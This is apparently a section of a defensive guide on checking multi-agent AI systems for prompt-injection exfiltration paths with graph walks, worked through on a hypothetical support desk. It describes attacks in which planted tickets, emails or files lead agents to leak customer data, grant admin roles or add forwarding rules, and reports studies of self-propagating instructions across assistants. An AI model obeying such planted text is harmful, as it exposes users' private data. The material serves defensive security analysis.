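### Why a clean result means something

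A test run shows only what happened in that run, while a search of the graph covers rarely used routes as well as common ones. Xavier and colleagues compared random runs with a graph search on 18 workflows, using ten runs of each workflow and 15 safety rules. The search found that one workflow could draft an email without a human reviewing it afterwards. The random runs missed this violation because they never took that route. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and put faults in them, so the result doesn't measure how often testing fails.

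If the walk flags no agent and the graph is right, an attacker can't use prompt injection to steal data. To see why, suppose such a theft did happen.

1. The data started at a private source and ended at an outbound sink. Every step it took followed a flow edge, so the graph contains a path from that source to that sink.
2. At least one agent on the path acted under the attacker's influence. Otherwise, all of them would have handled the data the same way without the attacker, and the leak would have been an accident.
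3. That influence began as text at an untrusted source and reached the agent along flow edges. If the attacker first tricked an agent somewhere else, that agent must have passed on a message, a note or a changed record.
4. The agent therefore has an untrusted source and a private source behind it and an outbound sink ahead of it, so the walk flags it.

This contradicts the clean result, so the theft can't have happened. The argument depends on the graph containing every relevant edge and label.

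The third step must also account for influence that doesn't involve copying text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent". The email changes what the agent does, but none of its text appears in the tool call, so a program that tracks copied text would miss the connection. The walk therefore treats anything an agent reads as able to affect anything it sends, which means it can enter an agent by any incoming edge and leave by any outgoing one.

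The second step can miss paths because private data can move without passing through an agent. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and can change the settings of a mail program, but can't open confidential messages. An attacker could send an email that persuades the agent to add a forwarding rule. The mail program would then send confidential messages to the attacker without any agent reading them. The mail program combines all three abilities, but a check limited to agents ignores it. The simplest fix is to apply the flagging condition to every program that moves data by itself. The three-search version has already computed the sets for those nodes, so this adds almost no computation.

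#### What a missing edge or label does

A single omission can make a dangerous system look clean. In the illustration, leaving out any one of the five edges from the inbox to mail, or the edge from the customer database to Records, would clear both Records and Notifier. Those are six of the graph's ten edges. Three of its five labels are just as critical: untrusted on the inbox, private on the customer database, and outbound on mail. An agent's own reply is a sink that is easy to forget. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* counts it as a way out when the person asking is untrusted.

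Extra edges are much less serious than missing ones, because an invented edge can add a false alarm but can't hide a path. Xavier and colleagues call a graph correct if it has no missing or invented nodes and contains an edge exactly where the workflow permits a step. A clean result requires only that no nodes or edges are missing. Their program recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but those cases used simple stand-ins for real projects. Wang and colleagues found nine real risks among 100 agents without warnings, which is a better guide to results on real code.

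The graph also has to include edges that an agent could create by granting access, installing tools or starting other agents. In one of Costello's tests on ServiceNow, planted text led agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. Someone with that role can open confidential records directly, through a connection that didn't exist when the attack began. Xavier and colleagues similarly argue that when a framework lets a workflow change while it runs, the old result may no longer hold and the new graph needs to be checked.

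*SoK* points out that malicious influence can remain after its source has gone. If the support desk stopped reading the inbox, hostile text from old tickets could still be in the notes, where Records could read it. A store therefore needs an incoming edge, or an untrusted label, for every source whose old content it still holds.

### Why a flag is not proof of a leak

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A flag shows that paths exist in the graph, but each edge means only that information *may* move that way, so the customer's details might never be able to follow the whole route. If Notifier could only fill a ticket number into a fixed template, the arrow from Records to Notifier would still be correct, but the customer's address couldn't get through. Timing can have the same effect. If Records starts each task with an empty memory and never reads a note and a customer record in the same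 task, the two inputs may never meet, although both have arrows into it.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* illustrates this with three tools that all run a system command. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value before the command runs, so the agent can't influence the command. The third passes the input on but includes a check against a list of permitted values. A reviewer who looked only for the command would treat all three as equally dangerous. For this reason, several edge types in the paper's program have names that begin with "may", such as "may_data_depend_on", and are treated as evidence to follow up. Safeguards are treated with the same caution, since a check found in the code may not work.

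The program found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects. It found evidence that a recognised source could influence 41% of them, and a possible safeguard for 13%. A separate, much smaller part of the study reproduced 22 behaviours in practice. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards that held under the conditions tested. However, 20 out of 22 isn't an estimate of how often a reachability flag is wrong, because the paper is an unreviewed preprint and it looked at sensitive operations rather than agents with all three parts of the trifecta. The result is still a good reason not to report a flagged agent as a proven leak.

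### Toxic flow analysis

The best-known commercial method similar to this check is toxic flow analysis. Invariant Labs (2025) released it about two months after its GitHub attack, by which time Snyk had bought the company. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and records how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The second picks out the sequences that would cause a security violation and scores them.

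Snyk's longer explanation describes a hypothetical variant of the GitHub attack in which data leaves through a web request tool that somebody added for testing.

A check for whether the trifecta is present only needs to look at an agent's full set of tools. Adding a tool never removes a label, so if the full set lacks one of the three labels, every smaller set lacks it too. This holds as long as each ability comes from a single tool rather than from several used together. Under the same condition, the smallest dangerous combination has at most three tools. The check therefore avoids going through every possible combination of tools, which Invariant Labs argues is necessary for securing an agent. An agent with n tools has 2ⁿ combinations, counting the empty one. That is 256 for eight tools, the median for a server in the random draw from the MCP registry, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the largest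 server's 300.

#### What each method reports

Toxic flow analysis reports a sequence of tool calls. For the GitHub attack, the sequence would be reading an issue, opening private repositories and creating a pull request. A witness path shows where the information goes but may not show which function moves it, especially in a drawing like the support desk's, where "mail" stands for both the email sender and the outside world. The sequence of calls is more useful than a witness path for writing rules that block particular calls while an agent runs.

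The scores are another advantage of toxic flow analysis. Snyk lists the type of data, the ease of the attack, the breadth of access and the kind of sink as possible factors, though it doesn't say how to weigh them. The walk flags a path that exposes production passwords the same way as one that exposes a list of meeting rooms, if both sources are labeled private. Toxic flow analysis can also use data from agents in production, while the walk uses logs only if someone has turned them into edges.

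The walk does not check for harm from destructive tools. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two toxic flows. TF001, a data leak, requires tools that together supply the lethal trifecta. TF002 requires only untrusted content and a destructive tool, such as one that deletes files or sends money.

The walk follows information from one agent to another, while TF001 describes one agent using a set of tools. A scanner that applied TF001 to each support desk agent separately would find nothing, as would Bernstein's check. Snyk's explanation describes a broader graph of agents, servers, tools and outside systems, but the three conditions still occur together within a single agent's execution. Nothing in the method prevents a scanner from tracing a hostile ticket through a shared notes store, but neither company's description includes such a case.

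The walk also comes with an argument for trusting it when it finds no exfiltration path. The two launch posts give no such argument, and they don't report how often the analysis misses a real flow or raises a false alarm. Invariant Labs calls its method the "first principled approach" to reducing these risks, but it is a vendor describing its own product.

#### What Snyk's current tool documents

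Invariant Labs first released toxic flow analysis as a preview in its scanner MCP-scan, which is now Snyk's Agent Scan. Snyk lists toxic flows among the problems Agent Scan looks for. The instructions for its demonstration use an option called `--full-toxic-flows` that isn't in the list of options on the same page, so users have to guess what the scanner leaves out without it. *Evo Agent Scan*, Snyk's product page for the company-wide version, calls that version an experimental preview. The page describes an inventory of the servers and skills on each developer's machine, with the risks of each, but doesn't mention flows between agents.

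Skills are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task, and they can bring in parts of the trifecta that a list of MCP tools would miss. An attacker can hide instructions for stealing data inside a skill that looks useful. The consultancy Thoughtworks said its teams had seen the danger in skills too, in an April 2026 update to *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in its guide to new technologies. Thoughtworks strongly encourages teams to perform toxic flow analysis and recommends Agent Scan, but it has kept the technique in its "Assess" category since November 2025.

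For a system like the support desk, the scanner is probably most useful for labeling skills in the graph. For example, its W011 warning marks skills that read from public websites or social media, which is a good reason to label them untrusted. Whoever draws the graph still has to add the connections between agents before running the walk.

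## Choosing the direction of edges

Each edge in the graph also needs a direction. Access edges, which point from an agent to whatever it may call, are the easiest to draw because configuration files and tool listings record those permissions. Flow edges, which point the way data moves, take more work. The support desk example used flow edges. A third option is to ignore direction, which is tempting when nobody knows who can write to what. The three rules produce different sets of flagged agents on the same system.

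### Three rules on the support desk

With access edges, the support desk looks like this:

```
Triage   --> inbox, notes
Records  --> notes, customer database, handbook, Notifier
Notifier --> mail
Web      --> web, handbook
```

The access rule follows these arrows forward from each agent and flags the agent if the walk reaches all three labels. The undirected rule does the same but can cross every edge both ways. The flow rule, as before, looks for an untrusted source and a private source behind the agent and an outbound sink ahead of it. With no depth limit, each walk finds these labels:

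| Agent | Access edges forward | Undirected walk | Flow edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | untrusted | all three: flag | untrusted, outbound |
| Records | private, outbound | all three: flag | all three: flag |
| Notifier | outbound | all three: flag | all three: flag |
| Web | untrusted, outbound | all three: flag | untrusted, outbound |

The access rule flags no agent, so it misses the path through Records. Records can reach the customer database directly and can reach mail through Notifier, so the rule would flag it if the walk also found an untrusted source. Hostile text gets to Records through the notes, but the walk from Records stops at the notes because a store doesn't call anything. Triage wrote those notes, and its access edge also points at them, so the walk would have to follow that edge backward to find Triage and the inbox.

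Access edges show who starts an interaction, which may have little to do with where the information goes. Suppose Triage sent its notes to Records as messages instead of leaving them in a store. An access edge would then run from Triage to Records, and the walk from Triage would reach the inbox, the customer database and mail. The access rule would now flag Triage, even though the same text passes between the same two agents in both designs. The rule is therefore reasonably good at finding one agent that can recruit another, as in Costello's attack on ServiceNow, but it misses hostile text that an agent later reads from a store.

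The undirected walk flags all four agents because every node in the support desk connects to every other by some route. Without a depth limit, this rule always produces the same result for every agent in a connected group, so it can show that the group contains all three abilities but not which agents combine them.

The flag on Web is a false alarm, because the walk reaches the customer database through the handbook, which Records can read but not write to. This flag would send a reviewer looking for a leak that doesn't exist. The flag on Triage is also a false alarm, strictly speaking, since no private data reaches Triage, but it would probably lead a reviewer to the real path, because that path starts with a ticket Triage reads.

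Flow edges flag only Records and Notifier, as in the previous section.

The advantage of the undirected walk is that it flags every agent that either of the other rules would flag, because any path that follows the arrows is also a path when their direction is ignored. If it flags no agents, there is no need to run the other rules.

### Converting access edges to flow edges

An analyst who starts with access edges can convert them one at a time:

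| What the agent does | Access edge | Flow edges |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a store | agent → store | store → agent |
| Writes to a store | agent → store | agent → store |
| Reads and writes a store | agent → store | both directions |
| Calls a tool that returns a result | agent → tool | both directions |
| Sends a query to a service outside the organisation | agent → service | both directions, with an outbound label on the service |
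| Sends a one-way message | sender → recipient | sender → recipient |
| Sends a message and gets a reply | sender → recipient | both directions |

The first three rows have the same access edge, so a graph with only access edges lacks the information needed for the conversion. Recording whether each agent reads or writes supplies that information.

Like a web fetch, a query can carry data out in its request. For example, an agent that checks a customer's address with an outside mapping service sends the address to that service. The query row is easy to get wrong because a lookup sounds like a read. The service also needs an untrusted label if strangers can influence its answers.

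The conversion is simple to automate. *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* (2026), a blog post, recommends Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts and rules. Its reachability check takes two rules: A reaches B if there is an edge between them, and A reaches C if A has an edge to some B that reaches C. Those rules work whichever way the edges point. Direction comes from the facts, so converting reads and writes takes one extra line each:

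```
edge(Store, Agent) :- reads(Agent, Store).
edge(Agent, Store) :- writes(Agent, Store).
```

SEAGENT, a program that monitors agents and can block their tool calls, makes similar conversions as events happen. It adds an edge from the agent to the tool when the agent makes a call, and another from the tool back to the agent when the result arrives (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). In one example, a text message tells an SMS agent to have a settings agent uninstall Slack. SEAGENT adds an edge from the SMS agent to the settings agent, then one from the settings agent to the uninstall tool. It blocks the call, so the tool returns nothing and SEAGENT never adds an edge from the tool back to the settings agent.

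#### Does a read request need its own arrow?

When a SEAGENT agent retrieves text from a document database, the graph gains only one edge, from the database to the agent. Information also flows from the agent to the database, because the request contains search terms. The support desk drawing also leaves out the arrows for such requests.

An extra arrow is usually harmless, but it can change a verdict. An extra arrow from Records to the customer database would make no difference, since only Records reads that database. Extra arrows from Records and Web to the handbook would create a path from Records through the handbook to Web, and the false alarm on Web would return.

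An arrow from a reader to the handbook belongs in the graph only if someone else can see the reader's request. If the handbook showed its readers a list of recent searches, Records could search for a customer's name and Web could read it there, so the graph would need the arrows. Other readers of an ordinary file can't see the request, so the arrow can be left out.

Write operations need a similar check. If a tool returns a fixed "saved" after every write, the reply carries almost no information. If it returns the whole updated record, the agent can also read that record, so the graph needs an edge back to the agent.

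### Stores that link agents

In the illustration, Triage can only write the notes and Records can only read them. Suppose an administrator gives both agents read and write access. This adds two flow edges, one from the notes to Triage and one from Records to the notes, and the walk now flags Triage too. Customer data could take this route:

```
customer database --> Records --> notes --> Triage

|
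mail <-- Notifier <-- Records <-- notes <-----+
```

The route passes through the notes and Records twice, which is possible because the store holds many notes and Records can run more than once. An attacker could use a ticket to tell Triage to collect any customer details it finds in the notes and leave a new note with instructions for Records to send the details to the attacker.

The path needs both new edges, because Records has to write customer data to the notes and Triage has to read it there. The access drawing looks the same after the change, since both agents already had an arrow to the notes, and the access rule still flags no agent.

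The number of pairs of agents connected by a route grows quickly as more agents share a store. If k agents can all read and write one memory, 2k flow edges connect all k(k − 1) ordered pairs of agents. For ten agents, 20 edges connect 90 pairs. With access edges, the same system has ten edges that all end at the memory, so the graph contains no path from one agent to another through it.

Sharing a memory this freely also removes much of the benefit of flow edges. Data that one agent reads can reach all the others, and all of them can send data out through any agent's outbound channels, so the analysis gives the same result for the whole group. A more precise graph won't help unless the permissions also become more precise. If the memory has separate folders and each agent can open only some of them, each folder should be its own node.

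The agents don't have to run at the same time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that hostile text can enter long-term memory in one session without breaking any rule, then affect what happens in a later one. An agent's memory can therefore link it to its own earlier sessions as well as to other agents.

A store can connect two calls that look unrelated, even within a single agent. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads content, writes it to a file and later runs the file. The last call takes only the file's path as its argument, so a reviewer who checked that argument would find nothing the attacker wrote.

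Instead of following edges through a store, an analyst could label the store itself. *Ghost in the Agent* counts memory retrieval as an untrusted source, along with web search and reading email. If the notes had an untrusted label, even the access rule would flag Records. But the analyst would first have to realise that a stranger's words can end up in the notes, which is the kind of thing the walk is meant to discover. A store that receives customer details would need a private label as well.

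### The order of events

The edges show where information can go but not when. For text to travel along a path, each step has to happen after the one before it. Suppose the support desk's logs show this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Records reads the notes |
| 9:05 | Records has Notifier send an email |
| 9:10 | Triage copies a hostile ticket into the notes |

A graph built from those logs contains the full path from the inbox to mail, but the ticket can't have influenced an email that had already gone out. The path is a false alarm for an investigator who wants to know whether the ticket caused a leak that morning.

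If the question is whether the ticket could ever cause a leak, the path is usually real, because Records will read the notes again. A design-time check over-reports only if the system enforces an order of steps that prevents the leak. For example, a nightly job might always run Records first and Triage second, then delete the notes. Every edge would be correct, so the walk would still flag Records and Notifier, even though the job would delete any hostile note before Records could read it. The reviewer could dismiss the finding but should record the schedule as the reason, since a change to the job could make the leak possible.

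The order of statements within a program also matters. In the example from *Beyond Predefined Sinks* where a fixed value replaces the agent's input, the replacement wouldn't protect the command if it came after it. A graph that recorded a program's variable assignments but not their order would look the same in both cases. The paper's analyser avoids this problem by tracing the command's inputs backward through the code.

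A graph can preserve the order of events by giving each event its own node. *SafeFlow* has separate nodes for messages and tool events. SEAGENT adds a new node for each tool call but keeps one node for each agent, so it loses some of the order. If an agent messages a second agent and then reads a hostile page, SEAGENT's graph contains a path from the page to the second agent, even though the message came first.

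SEAGENT limits this problem by starting a new graph for each round, which begins with a user's request. Ji and colleagues explain that with a permanent graph, SEAGENT would connect an old web search to an unrelated request for a photo and treat the combination as an attack. But clearing only the graph could make SEAGENT miss attacks. For example, the search might have returned an instruction to grant location access at the next request, which would still be in the agent's context. So SEAGENT also clears the context. When a later request needs something from an earlier round, SEAGENT restores that item along with the edges that show where it came from.

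### What other agent graphs use

AgentFlow, the program that draws graphs from source code, has control and data edges that correspond closely to access and flow edges. It also draws an undirected graph over the same nodes to show which components belong together.

Wang and colleagues use the undirected graph to list the components associated with each agent. Their security query combines the other two graphs. To match, a prompt must reach an agent along data edges, and that agent must reach a sensitive tool along control edges. The agent must also be able to pass arguments directly to the tool.

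In the sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found 973 component edges, 639 control edges and 1,222 data edges. Tool calls explain part of the difference between the control and data counts, since one control edge can correspond to two data edges. Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, the two simpler tools in the comparison, recovered control edges but no data edges. Anyone who uses their output has to apply the access rule or add the data directions by hand.

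Several other systems use flow edges, but their nodes differ. *AgentRaft* (2026) has no separate node for the agent. Its edges go from one tool to another that can use the first tool's output, such as from a tool that reads email to one that sends it. Li and colleagues use directed edges for memory operations and for influence passing between agents. An auditor traces backward from a suspicious event to find its source and forward to find its effects, much like the two searches in the walk.

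A language model can also infer flow edges from a record of the run, but an attacker may then be able to influence the graph. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a model reconstructs how an agent chose its tool calls. Some edges lead from the chosen tool and its parameters to the result. Others record which information the agent drew on. Hostile text in the record could trick the model into drawing this second kind wrongly, so the detector ignores it and searches the original tool results to check where a parameter came from.

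BloodHound Enterprise, a SpecterOps product that maps attack routes through company accounts, is closer to the access rule. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes its model of Microsoft's agents. Edges lead from a person to an agent they can invoke, from the agent to the identity it acts as, and from that identity to whatever it can access. An employee with no rights to a sensitive resource may still reach it through an agent that uses its maker's credentials. This direction makes sense because the attacker makes the request.

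BloodHound also handles unknown connections differently, by leaving them out. It adds the edge from an agent to another identity only after confirming how the agent logs in, and it omits several other relationships that it can't yet collect reliably. Shamir argues that an attack graph is useful only if its edges have "defensible semantics". Leaving out uncertain edges is reasonable for a product that helps a security team decide what to fix first, since false alarms waste the team's time, but it is a poor default for a check meant to show that no path exists, since a missing edge can hide one.

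Some tools don't specify a direction. The scanner agent-bom offers a search that, according to Glama's *Context Graph*, finds what else an attacker can reach after compromising an agent. agent-bom's *blast radius* adds that the search can go from one compromised server to others through agents they share. The first step of that path, from a server to an agent that calls it, runs against the access edge. The search could take this step if it ignored direction or if it followed flow edges, because the server returns results to the agent. A user could find out which it does by scanning a small test system in which two agents share a read-only store.

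The support desk shows that the three rules can disagree, but it seems that no published study has compared them on real deployments and nobody has measured how often they disagree. Wang and colleagues came closest by running AgentFlow on 5,399 programs, but they didn't report which agents each set of edges would flag on its own.

### When to use each rule

Flow edges are the best choice when the inventory records who can read and who can write. Of the three edge types, only flow edges directly represent where data and hostile text can go.

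Access edges are defensible when the analysis starts from an agent or account that an attacker already controls. The walk then only has to find private data and a way out, not an untrusted source. On the support desk, this version flags Records, which reaches both the customer database and mail. It still does not flag Notifier, because Notifier receives the customer details in a message and its only access edge leads to mail. Access edges are also useful for reviewing permissions, since each one corresponds to a permission an administrator can revoke.

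The undirected walk is defensible when nobody knows which permissions are read-only. This is common with MCP tools, since many have no read-only hint. Treating an unknown edge as two-way avoids missing a path if the agent turns out to have write access. But a single store that every agent reads, such as a company handbook, can then join hundreds of unrelated agents into one group and give them all the same verdict.

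Making only the unknown edges two-way is usually better. Suppose the support desk's administrators know every permission except whether Records can edit the handbook. With that one edge drawn both ways, the walk flags Records, Notifier and Web, but not Triage. The witness path for Web's private data runs from the customer database through Records and the handbook, so the reviewer knows which permission to look up. If Records can only read the handbook, the flag on Web goes away. Otherwise it stays, because customer details could reach Web through the handbook.

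## Choosing a depth limit

All the walks so far continued until they found nothing new. Some tools stop earlier, after a fixed number of edges from the agent. This depth limit applies separately to the backward and forward walks, so a limit of 3 can cover a path of six edges, three behind the agent and three ahead of it.

### The support desk at each limit

| Depth limit | Flagged with flow edges | Flagged with an undirected walk |
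|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | Records | Records, Web |
| 4 or more | Records, Notifier | all four |

With flow edges, Records is one edge from the customer database, two from mail and three from the inbox. The analysis flags it only if the depth limit covers all three distances, so the limit must be at least 3. Notifier is one edge from mail, two from the database and four from the inbox, so flagging it requires a limit of at least 4.

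No depth limit makes the undirected walk agree with the unlimited flow walk, because the undirected walk raises a false alarm on Web at a limit of 3, before it correctly flags Notifier at 4.

### Why a limit of 2 gives false reassurance

When agents message each other directly, a limit of 2 covers an agent, the agents it works with, and their tools. If Triage sent its notes to Records as messages, the inbox would be two edges behind Records, and a limit of 2 would flag Records.

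With the notes store between them, the inbox is three edges away and the warning disappears. The same ticket text still reaches the same agent, which can still look up the same customers. A team that moved from messages to shared notes could easily think the system was safer because the warning was gone.

A relay agent has the same effect at a limit of 3. Suppose the company adds a Summariser, which reads the notes and sends Records a digest. The inbox is now four edges behind Records, so a limit of 3 flags no agent. The summary might leave out the attacker's instructions, but the Summariser adds one edge to the path whether it rewrites every note or forwards it word for word.

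The number of edges also depends on how detailed the graph is. If every tool at the support desk had its own node, the text would go from the inbox through a ticket reader to Triage, then through a notes writer, the notes and a notes reader to Records, which is six edges instead of three. With a limit of 4, the search found both agents in the simpler graph but would find neither in this one, even though the system is the same.

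### Deciding and listing are different jobs

Deciding whether to flag an agent doesn't require a limit, because the search visits each node at most once.

Listing every path is much more expensive, because the program has to go through the same node again for each different route that uses it. Even if it lists only simple paths, which never visit a node twice, the number can be enormous. Among n agents that can all message each other, a simple path between two given agents can pass through any selection of the other n − 2, in any order. The total is

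Σ (n − 2)! / (n − 2 − k)!, for k from 0 to n − 2,

where k is the number of agents in between. A path with k agents in between has k + 1 edges. For ten agents, this gives:

| Most edges allowed | Simple paths between two given agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 65 |
| 4 | 401 |
| 5 | 2,081 |
| 6 | 8,801 |
| 9 (no limit) | 109,601 |

A search of the same graph covers only 10 nodes and 90 directed edges. With 20 agents, the search covers 380 edges, while the number of simple paths rises to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Only 5,221 of those paths have four edges or fewer, so a depth limit makes listing them practical again.

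In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Lynch (2025) explains that loops make the number of paths through an agent workflow grow exponentially, while an analyst can trace the data flow completely in a workflow without loops.

Listing only simple paths can also miss a real route. When Triage and Records could both read and write the notes, the route that opened up visited Records twice, so a list of simple paths would omit it. The two walks from Triage still find it because each walk is simple on its own.

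If a tool does apply a limit to its verdict, it should search breadth-first, because a breadth-first search always reaches a node by a shortest route first. A depth-first search follows one route as far as it can before trying another, so it can miss nodes that are within the limit. Suppose the limit is 2, and Triage both writes notes and messages Records directly. Searching back from Records, a depth-first search might reach Triage through the notes and stop there, having used both edges. When it later followed the direct message edge, it would skip Triage as already visited and miss the inbox, which is two edges from Records by the direct route.

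### Settings in existing tools

Glama's listing for agent-bom's context graph gives a maximum search depth of 1 to 6, with a default of 4. It gives no reason for the range or the default, and the setting doesn't appear on agent-bom's own package page. That page describes the product's main chain, which runs from an agent to an MCP server, a tool, a package and a credential. The default may be 4 because this chain has four links, but that is a guess.

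The routes that the context graph is used to find can be longer than the main chain. If each connection counts as one edge, a depth limit of 4 lets the search go from one agent through a shared server to a second agent, then through another shared server to a third. The search doesn't reach anything else the third agent can use.

Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* uses the same cap in an example query for AIHound, a tool that maps the credentials AI software uses. The "blast radius" query starts at each critical credential and follows one to four edges. The cap is easier to defend here because the query returns whole paths for someone to inspect. Users can also see the cap in the query and change it.

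Dolphin LLC claims that *AgentHound*, its tool for drawing attack paths through an agent's MCP tools, finds every path an attacker could take. That list can be long even if the graph has no loops. Each starting point adds at least one path for every target it can reach, so even a sparse graph can have more paths than edges.

### Do planted instructions survive several agents?

The best argument for a limit is that an attack may be less likely to succeed the more agents it has to pass through. If each handoff succeeded independently half the time, only about 3% of attacks would survive five handoffs. There is little evidence on the real success rates, and those rates vary a lot.

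The longest chains are in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated 36 groups of people at work and in their private lives. Each person had an AI assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not message each other, but they read and wrote files that their users shared. One file contained instructions to remember an attacker's goal and pass it on in future files. The first assistant to take in the goal counts as hop 1, and an assistant that picks it up from a file the first one wrote counts as hop 2. These are the shares of runs that reached each hop:

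| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no outside help | 38% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

In the first four rows, the attack also told assistants to send each file they wrote to the attacker's server, which added a fresh copy of the instructions to the file. In the last row, the assistants had to pass on the instructions without the server's help. That row also uses a stricter definition, counting an assistant only if it kept both the goal and the instructions for spreading the attack, so the gap between the rows overstates the benefit of the server.

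Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. Allowing for this, the estimated chance that a chain would continue to the next hop ranged from 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, chains reached hop 8.

Each further hop adds two flow edges, one from an assistant to a file and one from the file to the next assistant. The assistant at hop 4 is seven edges from the planted file, and the one at hop 8 is fifteen. A backward walk of six edges, the most that agent-bom allows, from the hop 4 assistant would not reach the planted file. With the server's help, the attack reached hop 4 in at least 24% of runs for every model.

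These attacks took a lot of preparation. The search for a working attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. A search against Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost; by then, about 20% of attacks were reaching a second assistant. Attackers targeting a company may not go to that much trouble, but someone who has found a working text can reuse it.

#### What carries the instructions

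How far the instructions get also depends on how agents pass them on. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran chains of up to five hops between agents on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant platform. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when each agent passed on a link to the attacker's web page, and 4.8 when agents recommended a malicious skill. Both methods deliver an unchanged copy each time. The average fell to 3.0 when agents had to write the instructions out themselves, because the wording got vaguer and less commanding with each copy.

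Because the chains were capped at five hops, the first two averages don't show how much further those chains could have gone. But the default model in these experiments, Minimax-M2.5, was the easiest of the five models to infect, so other models would probably have broken more of the chains.

A shared store keeps whatever an agent puts there, so it is more like the link than the rewritten message. At the support desk, the text can change when Triage writes its note but not while the note sits in the store. Counting both edges equally is therefore a poor way to estimate how much an attack fades.

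#### Evidence for and against fading

*SynChain* (2026) reports the sharpest decline. Its attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on a single task, 83.3% over two linked tasks, 35.6% over three, 6.7% over four and 1.1% over five. These results don't directly support a limit of 3 or 4, because the chain consisted of successive tasks rather than different agents, and the attack relied on a small model trained to hide malicious content in its own files. The agents also got worse at their legitimate work as the chains grew, completing 86.8% of tasks in chains of two and 58.9% in chains of five, which may explain part of the decline.

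An extra agent can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a folder and had Claude Code answer questions from it. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it gave the forged answer in 1 of 180 trials. When it relied on Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to read them and report back, it gave the forged answer in 75. With a second copy of Opus 5 as the reader, it never did.

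Opus 5 noticed the forgery's missing provenance in every trial when it opened the file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. In the other 84, the relay removed a warning sign that Opus 5, the stronger model, would have used. However, the forgeries were meant to produce wrong answers, not leaks, and explicit instructions to automated readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them.

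Smaller tests also gave conflicting results. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks that cascaded through a six-agent system succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 19% for instructions given directly. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. The same paper tested a main agent that coordinated several sub-agents. One prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when repeated up to 15 times.

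Long paths are probably harder to exploit on average, but these results don't support any particular cutoff. The two studies with the longest chains of agents used text designed to copy itself. An attacker at the support desk wouldn't need self-copying text, because Triage already copies tickets into the notes as part of its job. But the attacker's instructions would have to work on agents with different tasks, and the customer's details would have to get out through Notifier. A test on a chain of identical assistants is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

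Even the lowest rate for reaching hop 4, 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, isn't reassuring. It is based on only about three successes in 60 runs, but if it were accurate and attempts were independent, an attacker who planted 20 files would have about a 64% chance of reaching a fourth assistant at least once.

### Readable reports and crowded graphs

A report with thousands of paths is too long to be useful, and readability is the closest these tools come to a stated reason for limits. According to agent-bom's documentation, it splits its graph into several views, some with bounded paths, to keep each one readable "instead of forcing every relationship into one sprawling canvas". Readability is a good reason to limit what appears on the screen, but the program can still run the whole search first, then show one witness path for each agent and the rest on request.

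The other complaint is that an unlimited walk flags every agent in a dense graph. A depth limit helps least in the densest graphs, because everything in them is close together. If ten agents can all message each other, each is one edge from the other nine and at most two from anything those nine can use directly. A limit of 2 would flag all ten as soon as the agents together had all three abilities.

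In a sparser graph, a limit reduces the number of flags, but the flags it removes are not necessarily the false ones. On the support desk, lowering the limit of the undirected walk from 4 to 3 removes the correct flag on Notifier and keeps the false alarm on Web. If too many agents are flagged, it is better to check the direction of the edges or remove permissions that agents don't need.

### An unlimited verdict, with the shortest paths first

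A better design is to compute the verdict without a depth limit and use path length to decide which findings to review first. This keeps the useful part of the fading argument, since a reviewer starts with the attacks that have the fewest chances to fail.

Agents are a better unit for the depth limit than edges, because an agent can ignore or rewrite an instruction, while a store keeps it unchanged. The path from the inbox to mail passes through three agents: Triage, Records and Notifier. The count stays at three if someone draws every tool as a separate node or replaces the notes with direct messages. It rises to four if the company adds the Summariser, which is reasonable because the Summariser might drop the attacker's text.

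A breadth-first search finds the path with the fewest edges, which may not have the fewest agents. To find the path with the fewest agents, the program counts 1 for each step into an agent and 0 for any other step, and always continues from the node with the lowest total so far.

The criteria should include the sensitivity of the data as well as the length of the path. A path that runs through a cheap model may be riskier than its length suggests, as Haiku's reports to Opus 5 show.

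#### When a tool has to stop early

If a tool must have a limit, it should report when the limit cut the walk short. This takes only a small change to the search:

```
search(start, neighbours, limit):
    depth = {start: 0}
    queue = [start]
    stopped_early = false
    while queue is not empty:
        node = first item taken from queue
        for each next in neighbours[node]:
            if next is not in depth:
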